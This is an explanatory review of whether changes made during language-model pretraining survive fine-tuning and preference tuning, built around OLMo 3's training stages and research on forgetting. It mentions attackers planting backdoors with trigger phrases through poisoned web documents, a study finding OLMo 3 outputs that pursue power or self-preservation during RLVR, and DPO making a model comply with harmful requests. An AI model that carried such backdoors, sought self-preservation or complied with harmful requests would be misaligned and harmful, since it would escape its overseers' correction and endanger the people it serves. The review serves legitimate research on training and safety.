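# Whether changes made during a language model's pretraining survive fine-tuning and preference tuning

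## Training stages, checkpoints and what it means for a change to survive

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to fit trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through shorter training stages, collectively called post-training.

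Before post-training, a developer may remove texts on dangerous chemistry from the corpus, or add textbooks in a subject where the model is weak. An attacker may put documents on web pages, hoping that a crawler collects them and the model learns a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. A researcher may edit the weights of a saved model directly. The model usually goes through more training before people use it. Filtering achieves little if fine-tuning restores what the filter kept out, and if a backdoor survives fine-tuning, everyone who builds on the model inherits it.

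### One model from start to finish

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers document every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The table follows the 7-billion-weight "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The learning rate scales each update to the weights.

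| Stage | Data | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), other | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, synthetic maths, code, questions and answers | 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | Long documents (34%), midtraining data (66%) | 50 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.27 million prompts with responses | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
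| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse responses | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Prompts with automatic marking | about 105,000 prompts, 1,400 updates | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Midtraining uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, but about 14% of its mix consists of instructions with answers and written-out reasoning, the kind of text that post-training uses. Ettinger and colleagues included this text deliberately. A trial mix that contained it scored higher than one without it on every group of base-model tests, with an average of 50.7 against 48.8. The base model, meaning the model after all its training on plain text, has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like material. This is a reason for caution about studies that treat a modern base model as untouched by assistant training.

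The long-context stage extends the model's maximum input from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, but it can also cause some forgetting. In early trials, scores on base-model tests fell by 2.5 points with a mix of two-thirds long documents, and by 0.8 points with a mix of one-third long documents and two-thirds midtraining data. Reusing earlier data in this way is called replay.

In SFT, the model imitates example responses. For OLMo 3, other language models wrote most of these responses. About 90,000 of the prompts (4%) concern safety, so this stage teaches refusal directly, regardless of what the base model learned about safety. DPO then trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For OLMo 3, the better response came from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion.

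RLVR trains a model on its own answers. At each update, OLMo 3 wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts. A program gave a maths answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. For open-ended chat, another language model gave a mark between 0 and 1, so those rewards were not strictly verifiable. The training signal for an answer is its mark minus the average of its group of eight. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight get the same mark, the signal is zero and the developers discard the group. The model therefore learns nothing from prompts where it always succeeds or always fails. The developers also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

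The amount of post-training varies widely, even within this one family. The Instruct version, which answers without visible reasoning, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and then goes through another 3.4 billion tokens of SFT, 260,000 preference pairs and 450 reinforcement learning updates. A third version, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

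### The SFT and DPO losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes smaller. For SFT the standard form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The dataset 𝒟 contains prompts x with example responses y, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The response has |y| tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the response tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens of the example response. Pretraining uses the same formula on whole documents with no prompt, so SFT differs from pretraining mainly in its data.

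Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss for learning from preferences without reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_c)-\beta\log\rho(y_r)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each item in the dataset now has a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO, normally straight after SFT. The ratio ρ(y) compares a response's probability under the current model with its probability under π_ref. The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^{−z}) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strongly a given departure from the reference model counts. With a large β, a small shift in probability is enough to make the loss low. OLMo 3 uses a variant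 with β = 5 that divides each of the two terms by the length of its response.

At the start of training, ρ equals 1 for both responses, so the bracket after σ is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so both can become less probable as long as the rejected one drops further. The reference model also shapes the outcome, because the ideal result is the reference model reweighted by reward (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

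The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of text. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT and had an average score of 70.3. Continuing SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. Predicting what later training will do to an earlier change therefore requires knowing the loss as well as the data.

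### What the open lineages publish, and why forks matter

Most companies release only a finished model or no model at all. An open lineage is a series of models whose developers also publish the data, the recipes and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from successive points in training. Four open lineages come up repeatedly in this field.

Pythia is the oldest of them and the most tightly controlled. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) trained every model on the same data in the same order, so researchers can match each checkpoint with the exact text the model had seen by then. The models range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, used all 154 available checkpoints of the smallest one. Pythia includes only base models, so anyone who wants to use it to study post-training has to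 supply the later stages.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the OLMo 2 models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They also released thousands of intermediate checkpoints and the data for every training stage, from pretraining and midtraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The OLMo 3 release does the same for a longer sequence of stages and includes the final model from each one. In *SmolLM2* (2025), Hugging Face announced the release of a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on about 11 trillion tokens, along with the datasets the company had prepared, including the instruction dataset SmolTalk. The model's successor, SmolLM3, went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, so the series cannot be used to study the effect of that last stage.

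A checkpoint is useful mainly because a researcher can fork the run, which means loading the saved weights and starting several continuations that differ in only one respect. Everything before the fork is identical, unlike in a comparison between models from two companies. Forking also saves time and money. Training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Pretraining took roughly 44 of those days and midtraining a day and a half. A researcher who forks at the end of pretraining has to run only the day and a half of midtraining again. A change at the start of pretraining needs a fresh run, so experiments of that type mostly use small models.

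Ettinger and colleagues used forks throughout development. To test a dataset, they continued training from a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of that dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text. They compared the result with a control that got 10 billion tokens of web text, which let them separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of training for longer. The model trained on multiple-choice questions rewritten from Reddit threads scored 58.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 55.6 for the control. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 21.2, compared with 22.4 for the control.

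### The kinds of change

Studies of survival make five kinds of change.

- **Added data.** The Reddit questions are a plain case. A more pointed version is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers generate articles, reports and the like in order to implant a belief or a disposition.
- **Removed data.** A filter deletes texts on some subject. The model may still infer part of the content from what remains, and later training data may bring it back.
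- **Poisoned data.** This is added data with an adversary behind it. The effect often appears only when a trigger phrase is present, so ordinary tests find no difference between the poisoned model and a clean one.
- **Altered order.** The texts stay the same and their sequence changes, for instance so that one subject comes last.
- **Direct weight edits.** A researcher computes a change to selected weights, typically to make the model give a new answer to one question, and applies it without any training corpus.

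The order of the training data has some effect even when it is random. Walsh and colleagues ran midtraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 three times, shuffling the data differently each time. The three models scored 40.4, 41.4 and 40.8 on the maths tests that Ettinger and colleagues later ran. A deliberate change that shifts scores by around one point is therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of reshuffling.

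### Outcomes and retention

Suppose a changed model scores M₀ on some test before a later stage of training, and a control without the change scores C₀. Both then go through the same stage and score M₁ and C₁. Retention is the gap afterwards divided by the gap before:

$$R = \frac{M_1 - C_1}{M_0 - C_0}$$

If R is close to 1, the change is *kept*. If R lies between 0 and 1, the change is *diluted*. If R is negative, the change is *reversed*, meaning that the changed model has ended up on the other side of its control. R can also exceed 1, when the later stage widens the gap.

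A value near zero is harder to interpret. The change may be *overwritten*, meaning that nothing of it remains, or *latent*, meaning that the two models pass the same tests now but differ again after further training. A single test after a single stage cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to train both models again, for example on a little data related to the original change, and see whether one of them responds faster or differently.

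Many papers report the final score, the remaining gap, or the amount lost (for example, how far a refusal rate has fallen) instead of retention. These measures can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, two teams each add chemistry textbooks to pretraining and train a control without them. The scores are on a chemistry test out of 100.

| | Model A | Control for A | Model B | Control for B |
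|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 80 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| After SFT | 76 | 70 | 58 | 43 |

The textbooks had a more lasting effect on model B than on model A. B's lead over its control fell from 30 points to 15 during SFT, a retention of 0.5, while A's fell from 20 to 6, a retention of 0.3. A has the better final score, 76 against 58, and its score dropped by only 4 points where B's dropped by 12. But A's control gained 10 points, presumably because the fine-tuning data taught some chemistry, and this accounts for most of A's lost lead. The remaining gap and retention can also rank the models differently. If B's control had started at 10 instead of 40, the same remaining gap of 15 points would mean a retention of only 0.25, below A's.

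Someone choosing a model to deploy needs the final score, but finding out whether an early change survives requires comparing the model with a control that went through the same later stages without the change. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 23.5 on maths after pretraining, 59.8 after midtraining and 54.4 after the long-context stage. These scores don't establish that 85% of the midtraining gain survived, because nobody put a model without midtraining through the long-context stage. Two-thirds of that stage's data came from the midtraining mix, so such a model might well have caught up a good deal.

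Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 RLVR updates on the 7-billion-parameter Think model from two starting points, one after SFT alone and one after SFT and DPO. The change here is the DPO stage, not a change to pretraining, but the ratio is calculated the same way. The retention figures below are derived from the scores they report.

| Test | Lead of the DPO model before RLVR | Lead after RLVR | Retention |
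|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 2.7 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | −0.4 | 3.6 | −9 |

The average suggests that most of the benefit of DPO survived, but only about a third remained on programming and competition maths, where the initial lead was largest. The ratios in the bottom rows are mostly unreliable. When the same model retakes GPQA, its scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two models has a standard deviation of roughly 2.1. An initial lead of 2.8 is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and dividing by it yields noise. The BIG-Bench Hard result could reflect a latent difference that reinforcement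 learning brought out, or chance variation between the two training runs; one run on each side isn't enough to tell. The two runs also used slightly different prompts, because the developers removed problems that each starting model already solved easily, though they report that the choice of prompt set made little difference to the SFT model.

Measuring retention also requires the same test before and after a training stage, which is awkward when that stage turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues compared successive versions of their midtraining data mix on base-model tests and, after a short round of SFT, on assistant tests. The last version scored 3.4 points higher than the first on the base-model tests and 2.1 points higher on the assistant tests. This is decent evidence that some of the improvement carried over, but the two figures are on different scales, so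 their ratio of 62% is not a retention rate.

Format alone can produce a gap in scores. When the developers included chat data in midtraining with the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, the model scored 0 on GSM8K, against 49.4 for the same data without markers. The model had begun to put the markers into its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read, so the 0 did not mean that it had forgotten its arithmetic. With a chat layout in ordinary text instead of special markers, the score was 46.0.

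## What theory predicts about later training

The predictions are clearest for a training stage that runs until its loss can fall no further. Developers stop well before that point, but the ideal case shows which differences between a changed model and its control would survive training on a given loss.

### Supervised fine-tuning on covered and uncovered prompts

For a prompt x, let q(y|x) be the distribution of responses in the SFT data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the average SFT loss on that prompt as a sum of two parts:

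$$-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The entropy H(q) measures how varied the example responses are and does not depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution equals q. The formula does not include the starting weights. If 90% of the example responses to some kind of request are refusals, a changed model that began by refusing 20% of the time and a control that began at 70% both end at 90%, and retention is zero.

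A prompt that the data do not cover adds no term to the loss, so in the ideal case the loss doesn't determine how the model answers it. Training on other prompts may still change those answers, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers.

Most SFT prompts appear with a single response, so coverage in practice means the data contain enough similar prompts for the model to generalise. The safety prompts in OLMo 3's SFT data probably cover ordinary harmful requests well, so an early change to how the model responds to them should largely disappear. The same change might survive for requests in a rare language or an odd format. A backdoor is an extreme case of poor coverage, since the attacker picks a trigger phrase that nobody else is likely to put in a training set.

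### Preference training with a KL penalty

Preference training usually starts from a different objective, which rewards good responses and penalises distance from the reference model. For one prompt, with r(y) as the reward for response y, the training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* takes two steps. First, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

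$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y)/β = log π\*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

Since Z does not depend on π, J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π\*.

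For any two responses, the log-odds at this optimum are

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The last term is the same for every starting model. If two models are trained this way with the same reward and β, each using its own starting checkpoint as the reference, their log-odds shift by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

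Suppose a control model misbehaves in 45% of test conversations and a model with altered pretraining data misbehaves in 9%. Suppose all misbehaving responses get the same reward and all other responses get a single higher reward, so that training multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed factor. If that factor is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, the control's odds fall from 0.82 (0.45/0.55) to 0.50, which is a misbehaviour rate of about 33%. The same calculation reduces the altered model's rate from 9% to about 6%.

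| | Before | Odds × exp(−0.5) | Odds × exp(−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 33.2% | 3.9% |
| Altered model | 9% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 36 | 27.5 | 3.4 |
| Retention, from the rates | – | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Control's odds ÷ altered model's odds | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

With the stronger reward, the odds still differ by a factor of 8.3, even though both models would pass most safety tests and the altered data would seem to have made little lasting difference. If someone later trained both models with the opposite reward, the rates would return to 45% and 9%. This is a latent difference in the sense defined earlier, and it suggests that researchers studying rare behaviours should report odds as well as percentages.

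Preference training normally follows SFT, so it can preserve only what SFT has left. A response with almost no probability also stays rare unless its reward is very large. This matters for filtered data because preference training reweights the responses a model already gives and cannot add new ones.

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic in practice. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, and added the difference to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-weight base model. Across three model families, such combinations achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. The larger base model's knowledge evidently survived a shift learned on another model.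 However, they added the shift while generating text, and actually fine-tuning the two base models might produce different shifts.

DPO reaches the optimum above only with enough preference pairs. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a model that gives the chosen response 20% and the rejected one 10% has the same loss on that pair as a model that gives them 10% and 5%, even though the second model gives responses outside the pair 15 percentage points more probability. To reach the optimum, DPO therefore needs pairs that cover enough of the possible responses to each prompt, as well as enough prompts.

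### Forgetting as movement times curvature

The optimum of a loss gives no information about abilities that the later data do not exercise. For those, the usual tool is an expansion of the old task's loss around the current weights θ, when later training moves them by Δ:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

The gradient g is the slope of the old loss, and the matrix H is its curvature. Near a minimum of the old loss, the slope is about zero, so most of the damage comes from the last term.

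*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that doesn't require a minimum. It measures the divergence between the old and new models' token probabilities on old-task prompts. This divergence starts at zero and cannot be negative, so its slope at the start is zero. For small movements it is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, has large entries for weights that strongly affect the old answers. Doubling every movement therefore quadruples the divergence. If each weight acts separately, a weight with an entry of 100 that moves by 0.01 adds 0.005 to the divergence, and a weight with an entry of 1 can move ten times as far and add the same amount.

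Luo and colleagues also prove that the resulting change in average reward on the old task is at most B√(TK/2), where B is the width of the reward range, T is the maximum answer length in tokens, and K is the mean divergence per token. For 200-token answers scored 0 or 1, a mean divergence of 0.0001 can lower the average score by at most 10 percentage points.

This account implies that whether a pretraining change survives depends on where it leaves the model's weights on the loss surface, as well as on the later data. Two models with equal scores can sit in regions of different curvature, and the one in the flatter region should lose less performance in later training. Sharpness-aware midtraining is based on this reasoning.

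The learning rate most directly controls movement. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained students with 1 billion weights to match the token probabilities of teachers with 8 billion. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the students' average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Forgetting thus grew at least eightfold when the learning rate rose fivefold. This fits damage that grows faster than movement, though benchmark scores may not track divergence closely. With one of the two loss functions they tried, the extra forgetting was avoidable, because accuracy on the new tasks stayed between 71% and 73% at both rates.

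### RL's Razor

Models often forget less under reinforcement learning than under SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain this in *RL's Razor* by arguing that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the starting and final models, measured on the new task. They also argue that on-policy training, which uses answers sampled from the current model, tends towards the solution with the smallest divergence.

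Their simplest experiment shows how the second claim works. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4 every even digit is right. Suppose the network starts with invented probabilities of 50% on 4, 10% each on 0 and 2, 5% each on 6 and 8, and 20% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples answers and makes the even ones more likely by rewarding them. In the ideal case, this removes the odd digits and scales up the even ones in proportion, so 4 ends at 62.5% and 0 at 12.5%. The divergence from the start, KL(π‖π₀), is −log 0.8, or 0.22. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every even digit "0" also makes the network always right, but it puts 100% on 0, which gives a much larger divergence of log 10, or 2.3.

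In the ideal case, if developers omit the KL penalty, as those of OLMo 3 did, RLVR should erase differences in how often two models are right on the training prompts. It should preserve each model's relative odds among right answers, for example between two styles of proof of the same result. The smallest possible divergence is −log p, where p is the initial chance of a right answer. This is 0.22 for the digit above and 6.9 for a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, so hard tasks should cause more forgetting even with on-policy training.

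Shenfeld and colleagues' proof of convergence to the nearest solution relies on strong assumptions. The reward must be 0 or 1, the set of possible answers must be finite, and the errors in successive updates must have a finite sum. The possible models must also form an exponential family that contains a perfect model, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family. The nearest solution in the theorem is the one that minimises KL(π‖π₀), but the best predictor of forgetting in their experiments was the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π).

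The experimental evidence for the first claim is fairly strong in the small network, where a quadratic curve in the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT on labels computed to give perfect accuracy with the least divergence also caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is the best evidence that the target distribution matters more than the algorithm. The fit was looser in a language model with 3 billion weights, trained on maths, chemistry or tool use, where the curve accounted for 71% of the variation. In a further comparison on chemistry, training only on the model's own right answers behaved like full reinforcement learning, while an offline method with wrong answers as negative examples behaved like SFT. These results favoured the on-policy explanation over one based on learning from mistakes.

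The results from the small network fit the curvature account poorly, because weight movement multiplied by Fisher curvature, the quantity in the expansion, explained only 58% of the variation. But the expansion holds only for small movements, and the runs used learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so many of them may have moved the weights too far for it to apply.

Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When they trained the largest Llama model on an arithmetic puzzle, SFT raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. Reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings. SFT also caused little forgetting when the model rewrote the training answers at the start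 of each pass through the data. But the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

Piskorz and colleagues challenge the on-policy explanation. They varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and found that using the student's own text did not consistently reduce forgetting. In a sweep of learning rates on one task, teacher-written text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. This weakens the case for on-policy data as the general cause, although a student that learns from a teacher's full token probabilities gets much richer feedback than one that learns from a single mark per answer. Learning rate cannot easily explain all of Shenfeld and colleagues' results, since they tried overlapping ranges for both methods and compared the best trade-offs from each.

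Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget a good deal. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting with both methods. They argue that divergence on the new task predicts damage to an old one only when the two tasks are similar, which may explain the exceptions Chen and colleagues saw.

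Both explanations imply that SFT overwrites more than RLVR in a standard pipeline such as OLMo 3's, where the peak learning rate was fifty times higher in SFT. The released checkpoints therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

### Elasticity

A different theory treats the size of the pretraining corpus as the main factor. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that language models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from the pretraining distribution and return to it quickly under further fine-tuning.

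Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compression program. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token predicted at one half takes 1 bit and a token predicted at one eighth takes 3. Lowering the training loss is the same as shrinking the compressed file. They arrange the responses in each dataset as a tree of binary tokens and assume that a model of limited size learns only the top layers. When several datasets share one model, the probability of each branch is an average weighted by dataset size, so the largest dataset influences the compression most.

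The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂. When k is very large and l very small,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As D₃ grows, the fit to the alignment data changes about k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus has about 130 times as many tokens as the SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter Think model, so k would be about 130.

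The theorem describes one model fitted to all three datasets together, which resembles replay more than a sequence of separate stages, so it doesn't show that pretrained behaviour always survives later training. When SFT runs alone to its optimum, the model's answers to covered prompts match the newest data, however much text it was trained on before. The theorem also compares only rates of change, and a faster loss of fit to the alignment data does not by itself bring back the pretrained behaviour.

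The factor k also depends on a strong assumption about overlap. Ji and colleagues assume that the branch probabilities in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve with a minimum above zero, so every response has some probability in every dataset. If the datasets had no responses in common, the best joint model would divide its probability among them in proportion to their sizes. Enlarging D₃ would then raise the loss on D₁ and D₂ by the same amount, a ratio of 1 instead of k. The direction of the change is also unclear as printed. They define γ so that a higher value means better compression but describe a lower value as better, and in their theorem both values rise.

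Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving three successive checkpoints during SFT and collecting responses from each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later responses, and later checkpoints on earlier responses. The second direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some margins were clear (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the loss includes the entropy of the target text, so it would also be lower if the earlier responses were more predictable. Every checkpoint had also already been through some SFT, so the test doesn't directly measure a return to the base model.

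In the more informative rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. These results are hard to explain with the simpler accounts, because a model that simply retained part of its earlier training would not end up below one that had received less of it.

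Still, the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the fall alone is not evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The effect also appeared when negative examples came first and positive ones second. It may arise because longer training on reviews teaches a model the task so well that a few examples can flip the sentiment. The experiments support a narrower claim than the theory: a behaviour taught with a few thousand examples can be easy to undo, and more of the same training doesn't necessarily make it harder.

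### Predictions that experiments can check

1. During SFT, a changed model and its control should converge fastest on prompts that resemble the SFT data. Researchers can sort test prompts by similarity to those data and measure retention in each group. Equal retention across the groups would count against the coverage argument.

2. Preference training with the same reward should preserve differences in log-odds. If it takes the control in the earlier example from 45% to 20%, the altered model should go from 9% to about 3%. A result of 10% would mean that more than half of the log-odds difference had gone.

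3. If on-policy data protect earlier changes, reinforcement learning should retain more than SFT when both start from the same checkpoint, use the same learning rates and reach the same score on the new task. If movement is what matters, most of the advantage should disappear once the learning rates match.

4. Reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting when the starting model rarely succeeds, even if the final scores are equal.

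5. If elasticity is right, further training on neutral text should move an aligned model back towards its own base model. Two models with different pretraining data that behave alike after SFT should then drift apart again, and the drift should be larger after longer pretraining. Neutral text is essential here, because training on harmful answers would make both models worse under any of these theories.

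## What published checkpoint series show

Anyone can download published checkpoints from successive stages of a model's training and run the same test on each. This requires no new training and works on full-size models trained with realistic recipes. The results show at which stage a behaviour appears or fades. They cannot show what an earlier change caused unless there is also a control model, trained the same way but without that change.

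### Why before and after are not enough

A published series provides only two of the four scores needed to calculate retention, those for the changed model. In a hypothetical example, a developer adds safety documents to midtraining, and the model refuses 40% of harmful requests before SFT and 90% afterwards. These scores are consistent with a retention of either 0 or 1. Retention is 0 if the same model without the documents would have gone from 20% to 90%, because SFT has then overwritten the change. It is 1 if that model would have gone from 20% to 70%.

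A score that stays level is just as ambiguous, because the later stage might have produced the same score in any model. Each stage also changes the data, the loss and the learning rate together, so a difference between two checkpoints doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

Separating these effects takes extra training runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five post-training paths, including SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO and reinforcement learning in either order, because a single sequence mixes each stage's effect with what the model inherited from the previous stage. To test a change to the base model, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns midtraining of the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 from a released checkpoint, then gives the treated model and a control the same SFT, DPO and RLVR, a comparison that a published series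 lacks.

Testing a model only at the start and end of a stage can also miss changes in between. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for outputs in which OLMo 3 pursues power or self-preservation as a means to some other goal. Such outputs became more common early in RLVR, then less common than they had been at the end of SFT. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end of RLVR, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (25–46% and 13–33%).

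### Refusal rises in SFT and falls in DPO

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked how the values expressed by the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model changed during post-training. They used about 44,000 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A judge model scored how far each answer favoured each value, and the researchers used these pairwise comparisons to rank the values. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least.

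Refusals complicate this result. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the highest-scoring answers are consistently refusals, so a model can appear to care more about the value simply by refusing more requests. Sun and colleagues therefore built a second test from questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without refusing, and removed refusals from the scoring guide. The values that changed were still largely those associated with refusal, although the link was weaker. They concluded that most of the change during DPO came from models becoming less likely to refuse. The apparent shift in many values may therefore mainly reflect this one change in behaviour.

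They also tried to predict the DPO changes from the preference data alone. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen response, then measured how closely the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But most of the actual change was in refusal, so the method may have detected little more than a preference for compliance in the data.

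The outcome also depended on the starting model. DPO on 16,000 of the pairs changed the model's values only modestly. Swapping the labels on the same pairs had a larger effect and made the model refuse more. DPO on another dataset made the model less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. This is probably because the chosen responses were still more harmful than what the model would have written itself, and the DPO loss does not directly preserve refusals outside the pair.

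OLMo 3's pretraining probably did not cause the decline in refusals. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on OLMo 3's SFT and preference data. Its safety score was also lower after DPO than after SFT. They also analyzed the preference pairs using features extracted from the model's activations. This analysis predicted how the model's responses would change, accounting for about 90% of the variation between groups of features.

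Researchers have also retrained OLMo 2 on edited preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines harmful requests with a formatting instruction attached. One prompt asks for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The 7-billion-weight model never complied after SFT but complied in 95% of attempts after DPO. Without the word limit, both checkpoints always refused. A test that used only requests without formatting instructions would have suggested that the refusals from SFT had survived DPO intact.

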